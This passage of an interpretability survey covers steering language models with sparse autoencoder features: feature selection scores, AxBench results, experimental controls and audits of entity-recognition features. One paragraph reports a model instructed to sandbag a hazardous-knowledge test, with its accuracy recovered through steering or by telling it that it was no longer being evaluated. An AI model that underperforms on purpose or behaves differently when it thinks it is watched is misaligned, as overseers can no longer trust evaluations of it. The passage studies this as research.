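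Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those often produced words associated with their concept. For example, amplifying a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

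They discard every feature whose output score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a generated text of up to 20 tokens rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But this test is partly circular because the tokens it counts come from the same list the output score uses.

A better test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates how well steered answers express the concept, how fluent they are and how well they follow the instruction. Arad and colleagues report that selecting features improves SAE steering two to three times, but they compare their scores with those AxBench had published. Their own run without selection already scored higher than the published results. Compared with that run, selection with a threshold of 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546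 in layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21%). These averages also leave out concepts whose features were discarded, so the gains don't apply to someone who needs one of those concepts.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether a clear label is a useful hint that a feature will steer well. It covers 90 SAEs, with five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models. A judge model used each feature's description to predict whether the feature would be active on unseen passages, and the interpretability score is the share of passages it got right. To measure steering, the researchers took 100 features from each SAE, chose the steering strength on five instructions and scored the answers to five others on the AxBench scale from 0 to 2.

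Kendall's rank coefficient between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest in SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and disappeared in those with 520 or more. Interpretability therefore helps somewhat in choosing an SAE. But each data point is a whole SAE, so the result doesn't establish that the more interpretable of two features *within* an SAE will steer better.

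The paper also proposes a way to select features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}}$$

For each SAE, the researchers rank features by the absolute value of $\Delta C_k$, try several subsets of the ranking and keep the one that steers best. Averaged over the three models, the steering score was 0.15 without selection, 0.26 with the output score and 0.34 with the new measure. The new measure improves on the output score by about 30%, although the figure in the abstract is 52.52%. Some of the improvement may be luck, since picking the best of several subsets is another case of regressional Goodhart.

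After features were selected for their effect on the output, the link between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered seemed to vanish. The October 2025 version reports a coefficient of −0.069, but this relates interpretability to each SAE's *percentage gain* from selection, which doesn't show how well the SAE steers afterward. If one SAE improves from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100%, but the second still steers twice as well. The version published at ICLR 2026 uses the steering score after selection and again reports a coefficient near zero.

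### Fabricated names and refusal

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature that would stop a chat version of Gemma 2 2B from inventing facts about things that don't exist. They asked it 50 questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and 50 similar questions about real things. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. But when they amplified it by up to fifty times, the model didn't refuse any more often, and it gave two fewer correct answers about real things.

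The difference between the average activations on invented and real names separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. The researchers had more success with directions they built from the output vocabulary. One pointed towards cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The". At a high strength, it cut fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40%.

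The same approach worked for a formatting habit. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped it in code fences. Galeone and colleagues took the direction that promotes an opening brace over a code fence. The direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the wrapping for all their test queries, while none of 100 random directions did.

Closeness to a direction known to control a behaviour is not a reliable sign that a feature will steer it well. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between the cautious-words direction and a direction that promotes refusal was only 0.12. But the researchers also built a detector for code marks from the model's activations, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction that controlled the marks. Formatting is easy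 to steer and fabrication is hard, so a low cosine didn't distinguish the easy case from the hard one. One reason for the low cosines is that many directions can detect the same thing. Two near-perfect detectors of invented names had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

Galeone and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The formatting direction did so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction was a mediocre detector of invented names. This evidence covers only two behaviours, and the test requires a control direction already known to work.

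When the cautious-words direction was turned 15 degrees towards refusal, refusals on 30 hard questions about invented facts rose from 13% to 60%, with one false refusal on 55 real questions. The result is useful, but there is little evidence that the angle mattered. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80% and 90%.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a similar failure in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The model's best single SAE feature ranked an unknown name above a known one about 81% of the time, but steering with it didn't make the model any better at refusing in the right cases. However, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions for unknown entities that do affect refusal, so not every such feature fails.

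Part of the difficulty may be that "invented name" describes a situation, while refusal is one possible response to it. A model can detect an invented name without having learned to refuse.

### A worked case: reading a personality score

One developer's personal project, described on an online forum, gives an example of this gap. The developer fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model on replies with different personalities, each paired with a prompt that gave scores for traits such as neuroticism. Several SAE features then tracked the neuroticism score in the prompt closely, with correlations up to about 0.9, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect. The result is informal, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

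The developer separately compared the model's activations on anxious and calm prompts and found a direction that did make the model's replies more neurotic. When features were ranked by how closely they matched this direction, the number-reading features had a median rank of 7,695 and an average cosine of 0.027. Features that distinguished anxious from calm language had a median rank of 70 and an average cosine of 0.158. If all the directions have length 1, moving the activation one unit along the developer's direction takes a push of about $1/0.027 \approx 37$ along a typical number-reading feature, but only about $1/0.158 \approx 6$ along a typical anxious-versus-calm feature. The larger push also moves the activation much further in other directions.

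There are two reasons for caution. The developer found both the concept features and the behavioural direction by contrasting anxious with calm prompts, so some overlap between them is unsurprising. Also, in a later check of 90 replies, the neuroticism score in the prompt had almost no correlation with how neurotic the replies were (−0.015). If the model wasn't using the score, features that detect it could hardly control the model's personality. When the developer repeated the comparison for refusal of harmful requests, the detecting and steering features overlapped considerably.

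### AI agents that search for features

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find good features by themselves. Agents built on ten recent models searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings. The agents could write test sentences and see which features responded, but the benchmark measured steering only after they submitted their choices.

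The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 98.9 of reference features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. The steering score is the increase in how strongly the concept appears in the model's answers, compared with no steering or a random direction, whichever shows more of the concept. The best agent's steering score corresponds to a rise of about 1.3 points on the judge's scale from 0 to 4.

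Some of this shortfall comes from features that neither detect nor steer well. On the Portuguese task, four agents submitted features that had no steering effect and were also poor detectors. The one Claude Opus 5 chose responded more strongly to one of its English test sentences than to the Portuguese one. The expert features are better evidence of a gap between detecting and steering, because they detected their concepts almost perfectly but raised the judge's rating by only 2.3 points out of 4.

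A feature that detects a concept more selectively can be worse for steering. For real-estate listings, two agents rejected a feature because it was also slightly active on other kinds of advert. Kimi K3 accepted it and got a stronger steering effect, but the share of incoherent or repetitive answers rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

### Attribution scores against real edits

As a shortcut, attribution methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction without editing anything. The best known, SHAP, averages how much the result changes when a feature is added to each possible set of the other features.

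Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution estimates with the effects of editing features. They trained probes on SAE features from GPT-2 Small to tell positive from negative film reviews, then used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to rank the features by their contribution to the probes' outputs. They then edited the features and measured the change in how likely GPT-2 was to produce "wonderful" rather than "awful".

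With the more complex of the two probes, the three methods agreed quite well, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlation with the size of the steering effects was at most 0.28, and they couldn't predict which way a feature would push the model. Among features active in a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence also correlated only weakly with the size of the ablation effect, at 0.20 or less.

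One likely reason is that the attributions describe a probe, which can rely on information that the language model's later layers ignore. Attribution through the model itself might do better. GPT-2 Small is also tiny by current standards. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between methods as confirmation, since they may all miss the same thing.

### Choosing candidates to steer with

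The easiest improvement is to describe what a feature promotes as well as what activates it. Arad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend doing both, using the logit lens for the output side. This alone wouldn't have been enough for the "primary" feature, because the tokens it promotes are all versions of "primary". Its failure shows up only when someone amplifies it and looks at the next-token probabilities.

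That test takes one model run per feature, so a researcher can apply it to every feature whose label mentions the concept. The output score is useful if the promoted tokens fit the concept. $\Delta C_k$ doesn't depend on a token list, but it doesn't measure whether the feature promotes the right tokens, so a feature that makes the model repeat itself with high confidence could rank highly.

Better labels can also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used as labels the topic tags that people add to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to the features whose activity best predicted it, removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, the selected features steered about as well as a standard fine-tuning method, though not as well as prompting.

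Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which conflicts with Arad and colleagues' view that activations have little value for finding good steering features. The kind of concept may explain some of the disagreement. Text about baseball has a lot in common with a tendency to write about baseball, so a feature that detects the topic well could plausibly also produce it. It is less plausible that a feature that detects invented names would produce refusals, because the two have much less in common.

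A feature that has a weak effect when steered alone at one strength may still be worth keeping. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends trying a range of strengths, because the effect can change abruptly. It also recommends steering with several related features together, because other features may compensate for a change in one.

Scores based on single tokens are least useful for concepts such as deception, which can be expressed in ordinary words. For these concepts, it may be better to start from the behaviour, as the developer of the personality model eventually did. The developer found a direction that changed the replies, then broke it down into SAE features. A combination of the 32 largest was enough to steer neuroticism. There is already some evidence that features found this way control the behaviour, although their labels may be harder to read.

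## Running a steering test with comparisons and held-out prompts

A high output score shows that amplifying a feature changes the next token after a neutral prompt, but not that it will make a model more honest, or keep it talking about baseball, on the prompts someone cares about. To test for that kind of control, a researcher has to measure the behaviour itself in an experiment. The results can mislead if the researcher picked a feature that looked good by luck, or if the effect is real but has little to do with the feature's name.

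### Separate prompts for finding, tuning and testing

The researcher should start by dividing the prompts into three sets: one for finding candidate features, one for choosing settings such as the layer and the steering strength, and one, used only once, for measuring the final effect. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, split their multiple-choice questions roughly 60/20/20 in this way. They turned each question into many prompts by changing the wording around it and the order of the answers. Splitting the original questions rather than the prompts kept versions of the same question from ending up in both the search and the test.

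A method for choosing features can also overfit the data used to tune it. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method, which matches features to topic tags, on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and seven of their eleven Stack Exchange sites. They held out another layer and the other four sites to check whether the method generalized.

A simple calculation shows how much regressional Goodhart can inflate a steering result. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 features on 100 prompts each. The unsteered model shows the behaviour half the time, and none of the features has any effect. The share of answers with the behaviour will still vary from feature to feature, with a standard deviation of

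$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The best of the 1,000 useless features will score about 66%, which is 16 points, or about 3.2 standard deviations, above the 50% baseline. A single useless feature would score that high only about once in a thousand tries, so the result looks very convincing to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999. On 100 fresh prompts, the same feature's expected score is back at the 50% baseline.

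The researcher could instead demand stronger evidence from the original search. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold for a chance result by the number of attempts, so with 1,000 attempts the best result would need at least 70 successes out of 100. But each layer, strength and prompt wording the researcher tried also counts as an attempt, and it's easy to lose track of them. A fresh test doesn't require this count.

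A noisy search can also miss a good feature. If one of the 1,000 features adds 10 points, it will typically score about 60%, below the useless feature that scores highest by chance. With 1,000 prompts per feature, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points and the best useless feature reaches only about 55%, so the good feature will typically score highest. If running that many prompts is impractical, the researcher can retest the fifty best features on new prompts before choosing one for the final test.

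### Fixing the settings and predicting the result

Before the final test, the researcher writes down the layer, the tokens to edit, the steering strength and the scoring rule. Experiments differ widely in which tokens they edit. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features on every token, including the marker that opens the text, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited only part of the prompt, such as the question or the list of answers.

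Steering strength needs particular care because trying several strengths gives steering extra chances to succeed. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on five instructions, and scored it on five others. Without this split, they would have compared the best of 14 steering attempts with one prompting attempt.

The researcher should also predict which way the behaviour will move. If a feature controls flattery, amplifying it should produce more flattery and suppressing it should produce less. If amplifying and suppressing a "careful reasoning" feature both lower the model's accuracy, the edits are probably just disrupting the model. Someone who tried only suppression would have wrongly taken the drop as confirmation of the name.

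To test suppression, the researcher needs some prompts on which the feature is active and the behaviour is common, because a behaviour that appears in 2% of answers can fall by at most two percentage points.

The person or judge model scoring the answers shouldn't know which ones came from the steered model. The researcher can mix steered, unsteered and comparison answers in random order and remove anything that identifies them. The researcher also has to decide in advance how to count unusable answers. Suppose steering turns 40 of 100 answers into gibberish and 30 of the other 60 are correct. Accuracy is 30% if gibberish counts as wrong and 50% if the researcher leaves it out.

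Finally, each prompt should run both with and without steering, so that the researcher can measure the change prompt by prompt. Suppose that on $n = 400$ prompts the behaviour appears in $b = 30$ answers where it was absent before, and disappears from $c = 10$ where it was present. The effect and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n} = 5 \text{ points}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

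The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 8.1 points, so the effect is unlikely to be zero. If the researcher treated the results as two separate samples, even though the prompts were the same, then with a baseline near 50% the interval would run from −1.9 to 11.9 and the test would look inconclusive. Several answers to one prompt don't count as several prompts, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

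### What each comparison rules out

A difference between the steered and unsteered models shows only that the edit had an effect. To attribute that effect to the feature, the researcher repeats the test with other edits and methods.

Steering with a random direction tests whether any push of the same size would have the same effect as the feature. The random push has to be as long as the feature's. With clamping, that length varies by token, so the researcher has to match it at each token. If the feature were no different from a random direction, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 random directions.

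But random directions are a weak comparison. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 2,500 numbers per token, that's 0.02, so a random push of 50 units moves the activation only about one unit along the direction that controls the behaviour. Many SAE features could move it further even if they had nothing to do with the concept.

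Other SAE features that are active on the same prompts are a harder comparison, because their directions come from patterns that occur in the model's activations. Ideally, these features are active about as often as the chosen feature, and the edits are equally large.

An informal experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, shows why a steering test should include unrelated features for comparison. The experimenters told the model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to recover the correct answers by steering with 15 hand-picked SAE features. Some features related to evaluation or sandbagging recovered part of the lost accuracy, but so did a feature for Japanese emoticons. A feature for accuracy and truthfulness, which sounded much more promising, had no significant effect.

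The experimenters couldn't explain the emoticon result. One possibility is that any large enough disturbance makes the model stop following the instruction to fail. Earlier work had recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise, and a reader of the write-up asked how well a random vector would do at the same layer. The experimenters also left refusals and gibberish out of the accuracy figures, though they said refusals were too rare to matter much.

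The SAE itself can be another source of error. Its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ differs from the real activation $\mathbf{r}$ by an error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}$. If a researcher clamps a feature to $c$ and passes on the edited reconstruction, the model receives

$$\mathbf{r}' = \hat{\mathbf{r}} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{e} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

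Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction both changes the feature and removes the error $\mathbf{e}$. If an SAE leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, its error is about 59% as long as the typical activation, measured from the mean, so removing it could easily matter more than editing the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the error-preserving edit, which adds $\mathbf{e}$ back, as Templeton and colleagues did with the bridge feature. If a researcher uses the bare reconstruction, the right comparison is the same reconstruction with no features edited.

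In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this replacement with no feature edited. In a small Llama model, the reconstruction from a TopK SAE with 64 active features raised next-token loss by 0.10. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct token about 10% less probability on average. Their own SAE lowered the loss by 0.20, but it used information about the correct next token to choose which layer to rebuild for each token. An SAE could therefore appear to harm or help a model before anyone edits the feature being tested.

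Comparing steering with prompting tests whether the feature is worth using. In the sandbagging experiment, adding a few sentences to the prompt to tell the model it was no longer in an evaluation also worked. Someone who only wants the behaviour may not need the feature if a prompt can produce it, though a good prompt doesn't refute the claim that the feature controls the behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That seems right for a test of what a feature does, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a tool.

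A difference-of-means vector tests whether the SAE adds anything. The researcher takes labelled examples with and without the concept and subtracts the average activations:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{\mathbf{h} \in H^+} \mathbf{h} \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{\mathbf{h} \in H^-} \mathbf{h}$$

If the researcher used labelled examples to choose the feature, the same examples can produce a difference-of-means vector without an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. A difference of means in the ordinary activations scored 84.5 on it, and one built from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods got their best results at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

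### AxBench and what came after

The largest early comparison was AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models and tried to make each model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

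The researchers also tested how well each method could tell texts with the concept from texts without it. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, their own method, trains one direction for both detecting the concept and steering.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
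|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The average SAE score of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six included the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. This is because an answer scores above zero only if all three ratings are at least 1, and its overall score is then at least 1. By the same reasoning, at least 45% of the answers steered by prompting met all three criteria.

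Features chosen for how well they detected the concept were much better detectors but no better at steering. Probes detected the concept almost perfectly but ranked near the bottom for steering.

Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAE result, since the automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Later work by Arad and colleagues supports this. In their own comparison, features selected by output score steered better than any other method that edits activations at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, although prompting still scored more than twice as high.

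Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason prompting works better. They compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same push everywhere. They therefore trained a method that works out the size of the push from the activation itself:

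$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r} + b)\,\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering direction, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ set how strongly it is applied at each token. Like an SAE feature, the method uses one vector for detection and another for steering, but here both vectors are trained to imitate a successful prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method beats earlier activation steering and compares well with prompting on AxBench.

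*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) compares LoRA with a small trained component called a shift adapter. In the smaller Gemma model, the adapter came within 6% of LoRA's steering score on all 500 concepts. The researchers tried six training rates for the adapter and four for LoRA, then kept the one with the best steering score for each method, which gave the adapter slightly more chances to score well.

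AxBench's poor SAE scores therefore don't show a limit on activation steering in general. But the strongest later results come from directions that researchers trained to produce the behaviour, so they provide little evidence about a feature picked from a dictionary because of its name. A single average also doesn't show how consistent a method is. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeats earlier advice to report the variation between results, and breaks the overall score into its three parts. The separate parts help show whether a score is low because the concept never appears or because the answers are unreadable.

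### An audit of features for wrong answers

The October 2026 audit by Nourbakhsh and colleagues shows how much a careful test can change the picture. They looked for SAE features that predict wrong answers in two small Gemma 3 models, using eight multiple-choice datasets. Multiple choice gives an exact measure of the model's preference, the margin

$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's raw score for the letter of the correct answer and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is its score for the strongest wrong one. An edit that raises the margin moves the model towards the correct answer.

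A feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's layout, the order of the options or the subject of the question. The researchers measured how strongly each feature responded to these and dropped any that ranked in the top fifth on at least one. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and several other filters, and 55 reached the final test.

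For each feature, they took up to ten test prompts on which it was most active and tried five edits. They set the feature to zero, set it to its average value, and raised it by one, two and four standard deviations. They did the same with randomly chosen features that were also active on test prompts.

When they edited the question or the list of answers, the margin moved by 0.187 on average for the selected features and 0.146 for the random ones. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.014 to 0.067, so the selected features seem to have somewhat more influence. These averages ignore direction. With signs included, the average change was +0.002 for edits to the question and −0.005 for edits to the answers, because pushes towards the correct answer and away from it cancelled out.

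Of 41,280 edits with the selected features, only 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that the selected features corrected 0.189% of the initially wrong answers, against 0.058% for the random features, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. But each combination of a feature and a prompt went through five edits, and the 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations. If each combination counts once, the advantage is very small, with corrections in 14 of 8,256 combinations (0.17%) for the selected features and 8 of 5,709 (0.14%) for the random features.

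Stronger steering didn't reliably have a stronger effect either. The average size of the change grew from 0.164 at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four, but the change grew at every step in only 51.8% of the combinations with selected features and 46.6% of those with random ones. That figure would be close to 100% if the effect simply scaled with steering strength, and about 17% if the three sizes came in random order. The edits therefore have some regular effect on the margin, but the selected features are hardly more regular than the random ones.

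The result also depended on where the researchers made the edit. At the final token of the prompt, the random features moved the margin more than the selected ones did (0.237 against 0.154). After the researchers adjusted for edit size and other differences, the selected features kept a clear advantage only for edits to the list of answers. The adjusted figures are more trustworthy than the raw ones because the random features didn't exactly match the selected ones in how often they were active or how large the edits were.

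The researchers also adapted an earlier method for finding hallucination features. The features it selected moved the margin by 1.76 on average, roughly ten times as much as the others, but didn't correct significantly more answers. Of these features, 95.5% failed the screening for layout, order and topic in every setting where the method had selected them. They were also active on more than half the prompts, while a typical selected or random feature was active on about one in 750. A large effect on the model's scores is therefore weak evidence that a feature does what its name suggests.

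Both models are small, and the researchers edited only one feature at a time. Editing several together might correct more errors. Even so, someone who measured only the average size of the change would have concluded that these features control whether the model answers correctly.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average that moves in the predicted direction can also hide opposite effects on some prompts. If steering raises a behaviour's score by one point on 70% of prompts and lowers it by one point on the other 30%, the average still rises by 0.4 points.

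*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) presents the first measurements of how steering varies from one example to the next. Some concepts were impossible to steer, and some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Researchers now often call an input anti-steerable when steering shifts the model's behaviour the wrong way on it.

Part of the cause was what the paper calls steerability bias, meaning that whether a vector worked on a question depended partly on which token represented the target answer or where that answer appeared. For example, a vector meant to make a model more agreeable might work well when the agreeable answer is option A and badly when it is option B. Simple changes to the training data didn't solve the problem, but a tester can at least detect it by running every multiple-choice question with the options in both orders.

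The paper also reports that vectors generalised less well when they pushed a model towards something it doesn't normally do. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to change its behaviour.

The wording around a question can matter just as much. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on classifying the sentiment of film reviews in which the same kind of intervention improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 points with another. A researcher who had tested only the first template would have overestimated how reliably the intervention works. The final test should therefore include templates, system prompts and kinds of task that were not used in the search or the tuning. It should report the results for each separately as well as together, along with the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

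Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether unreliable vectors can be spotted in advance. He tested vectors on 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Each training pair $j$ has an activation $\mathbf{a}_j^+$ for an answer that shows the behaviour and $\mathbf{a}_j^-$ for one that doesn't. The steering vector $\mathbf{s}$ is the average of the differences, and their agreement with it is

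$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\!\left(\mathbf{a}_j^+ - \mathbf{a}_j^-,\ \mathbf{s}\right).$$

If every pair differs in the same way, the agreement is 1 and a single direction describes the behaviour well. The average direction fits none of the pairs closely when they differ in many ways. Braun found that steering was more reliable when agreement was higher and when the two kinds of answer were more clearly separated along the steering vector. He suggests that steering vectors are unreliable when the model represents the behaviour in a more complicated way than one straight direction can capture.

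Good separation is probably a useful sign only if the examples differ in the behaviour that the researcher wants to change. Braun's pairs differ in whether the *answer* shows the behaviour. The invented-names experiment seems to conflict with the separation result, because its direction separated invented names from real ones perfectly but adding it made refusals rarer. However, those examples differed in the *question*.

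Both measures take little compute, because they need only the training activations and no steered answers. They can help a researcher decide which vectors to test fully, but the evidence for them comes from one model released in 2023 and from questions with two possible answers. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one was usually hard to steer with the others. This suggests that rewriting the training prompts is unlikely to make such a behaviour easier to steer.

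Wu and colleagues also cite a successful project, which used SAE features to stop a model writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. No alternative in the comparison was better both at preventing them and at preserving the model's other abilities. The method may have worked partly because the behaviour was narrow and success was easy to recognise.

The most encouraging evidence on generalisation comes from Beaglehole and colleagues, who reported in *Science* in 2026 that concept vectors transfer across human languages. This makes it much less likely that the vectors merely picked up the vocabulary of their English training examples, since such vectors would be unlikely to work in another language. The vectors came from labelled examples rather than an SAE dictionary, but researchers can run the same test on any named feature. They can choose the feature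 and its strength using English prompts, then measure the effect in languages they didn't use for either choice.

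## Testing whether the model itself uses the feature

If steering a feature changes a behaviour on new prompts, or even in new languages, that is good evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the unedited model produces it. A large change to the feature's value can affect any later computation that is sensitive to the feature's direction, including computations that its ordinary values never trigger. Showing that a model declines a question *because* its "unknown entity" feature is active requires an experiment in which the feature only takes values that occur on real text.

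### Swapping values between matched questions

Che and Li test sufficiency and use on pairs of inputs. Each pair has a target, which tends to produce the behaviour, and a comparison, which is as similar as possible but tends not to. In their main audit, the behaviour is abstention, where the model gives no real answer and instead says that it doesn't know, can't answer or doubts that the thing exists. A comparison question might be "Who directed the movie *12 Angry Men*?", with the target asking the same about a film too obscure for the model to have learned about.

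Suppose the unknown-entity feature has the value 3 on the last token of *12 Angry Men* and 8 on the last token of the obscure title. The tests then go as follows:

- *Installation* runs the question about *12 Angry Men* with the feature set to 8. If that value is enough to cause abstention, the model should now decline to name a director it knows.
- *Removal* runs the question about the obscure film with the feature set to 3. If the model depends on the feature, it should abstain less and start naming people.
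- *Downstream rescue* also uses the obscure film, but begins with an edit to an earlier layer that makes the film look more familiar. This lowers both the feature and the abstention rate. With that edit still in place, the researcher sets the feature back to 8. If abstention returns, the earlier edit was working through the feature.

Installation and removal together are called interchange. One pair gives only a yes or a no, so the researcher averages over many pairs and compares the result with the difference that exists without any editing. Number the comparison 0 and the target 1, and let $B_{ij}$ be the average behaviour on input $i$ when the feature has its natural value from input $j$. For example, $B_{01}$ is the result of installation. The natural contrast is

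$$\Delta = B_{11} - B_{00},$$

and the ratios for installation and removal are

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{\Delta}.$$

For rescue, let $B_U$ be the average behaviour on the target under the earlier edit alone, and $B_{U+R}$ the average once the feature is back at its natural value:

$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{B_{U+R} - B_U}{B_{11} - B_U}.$$

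A ratio of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole difference, and 0 means it accounts for none. Che and Li measure sufficiency with the installation ratio. They measure use with the larger of the removal and rescue ratios, because a feature can matter to the model and still score low on one of them.

### The audit of the entity features

The features come from *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then picked the SAE features that best separated the two groups.

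Che and Li confirmed the association on 800 held-out entities. Given one known and one unknown entity, the known-entity feature ranked them correctly about 87% of the time and the unknown-entity feature about 75%. The published steering method also controlled abstention, raising it from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities, with a rise of at least 42 points for each kind of entity. Under the original scoring rule, which looks for set phrases, the steered rate would have been 92%, so the size of the effect depends partly on how abstentions are counted.

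But the steering pushed the feature to about 118, while its highest natural value on a fresh set of 400 questions was under 32 and its median was about 5. Che and Li therefore set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the entity's name. At 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural values, abstention went from 37.0% to 38.5%. The 95% interval for this change runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so there may be no effect. At 118, abstention rose to 49%.

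Even that 12-point rise is much smaller than the 46 points from the published method, which pushed every token from the name to the end of the prompt. The two experiments used different questions, but both sets came from the same pool. Much of the published effect therefore seems to come from also pushing the tokens after the name.

For the interchange test, Che and Li matched 148 known entities with 148 unknown ones. The model abstained on 45 of the known and 86 of the unknown, a natural contrast of 27.7 percentage points. When they installed the unknown entities' feature values in the questions about known ones, 13 answers turned into abstentions and 8 abstentions turned into answers. That is a net change of 5 in 148, or 3.4 points:

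$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{3.38}{27.70} \approx 0.12.$$

The other 24 points of the difference depend on something other than the feature's value. Removal gave a ratio of 0.07. The known-entity feature scored 0.05 on installation and 0.20 on removal.

These ratios are imprecise. The interval for 0.12 runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could carry anywhere from none to about a third of the contrast, but it is unlikely to carry most of it. Che and Li also didn't run the rescue test on either feature, so the use score could be higher.

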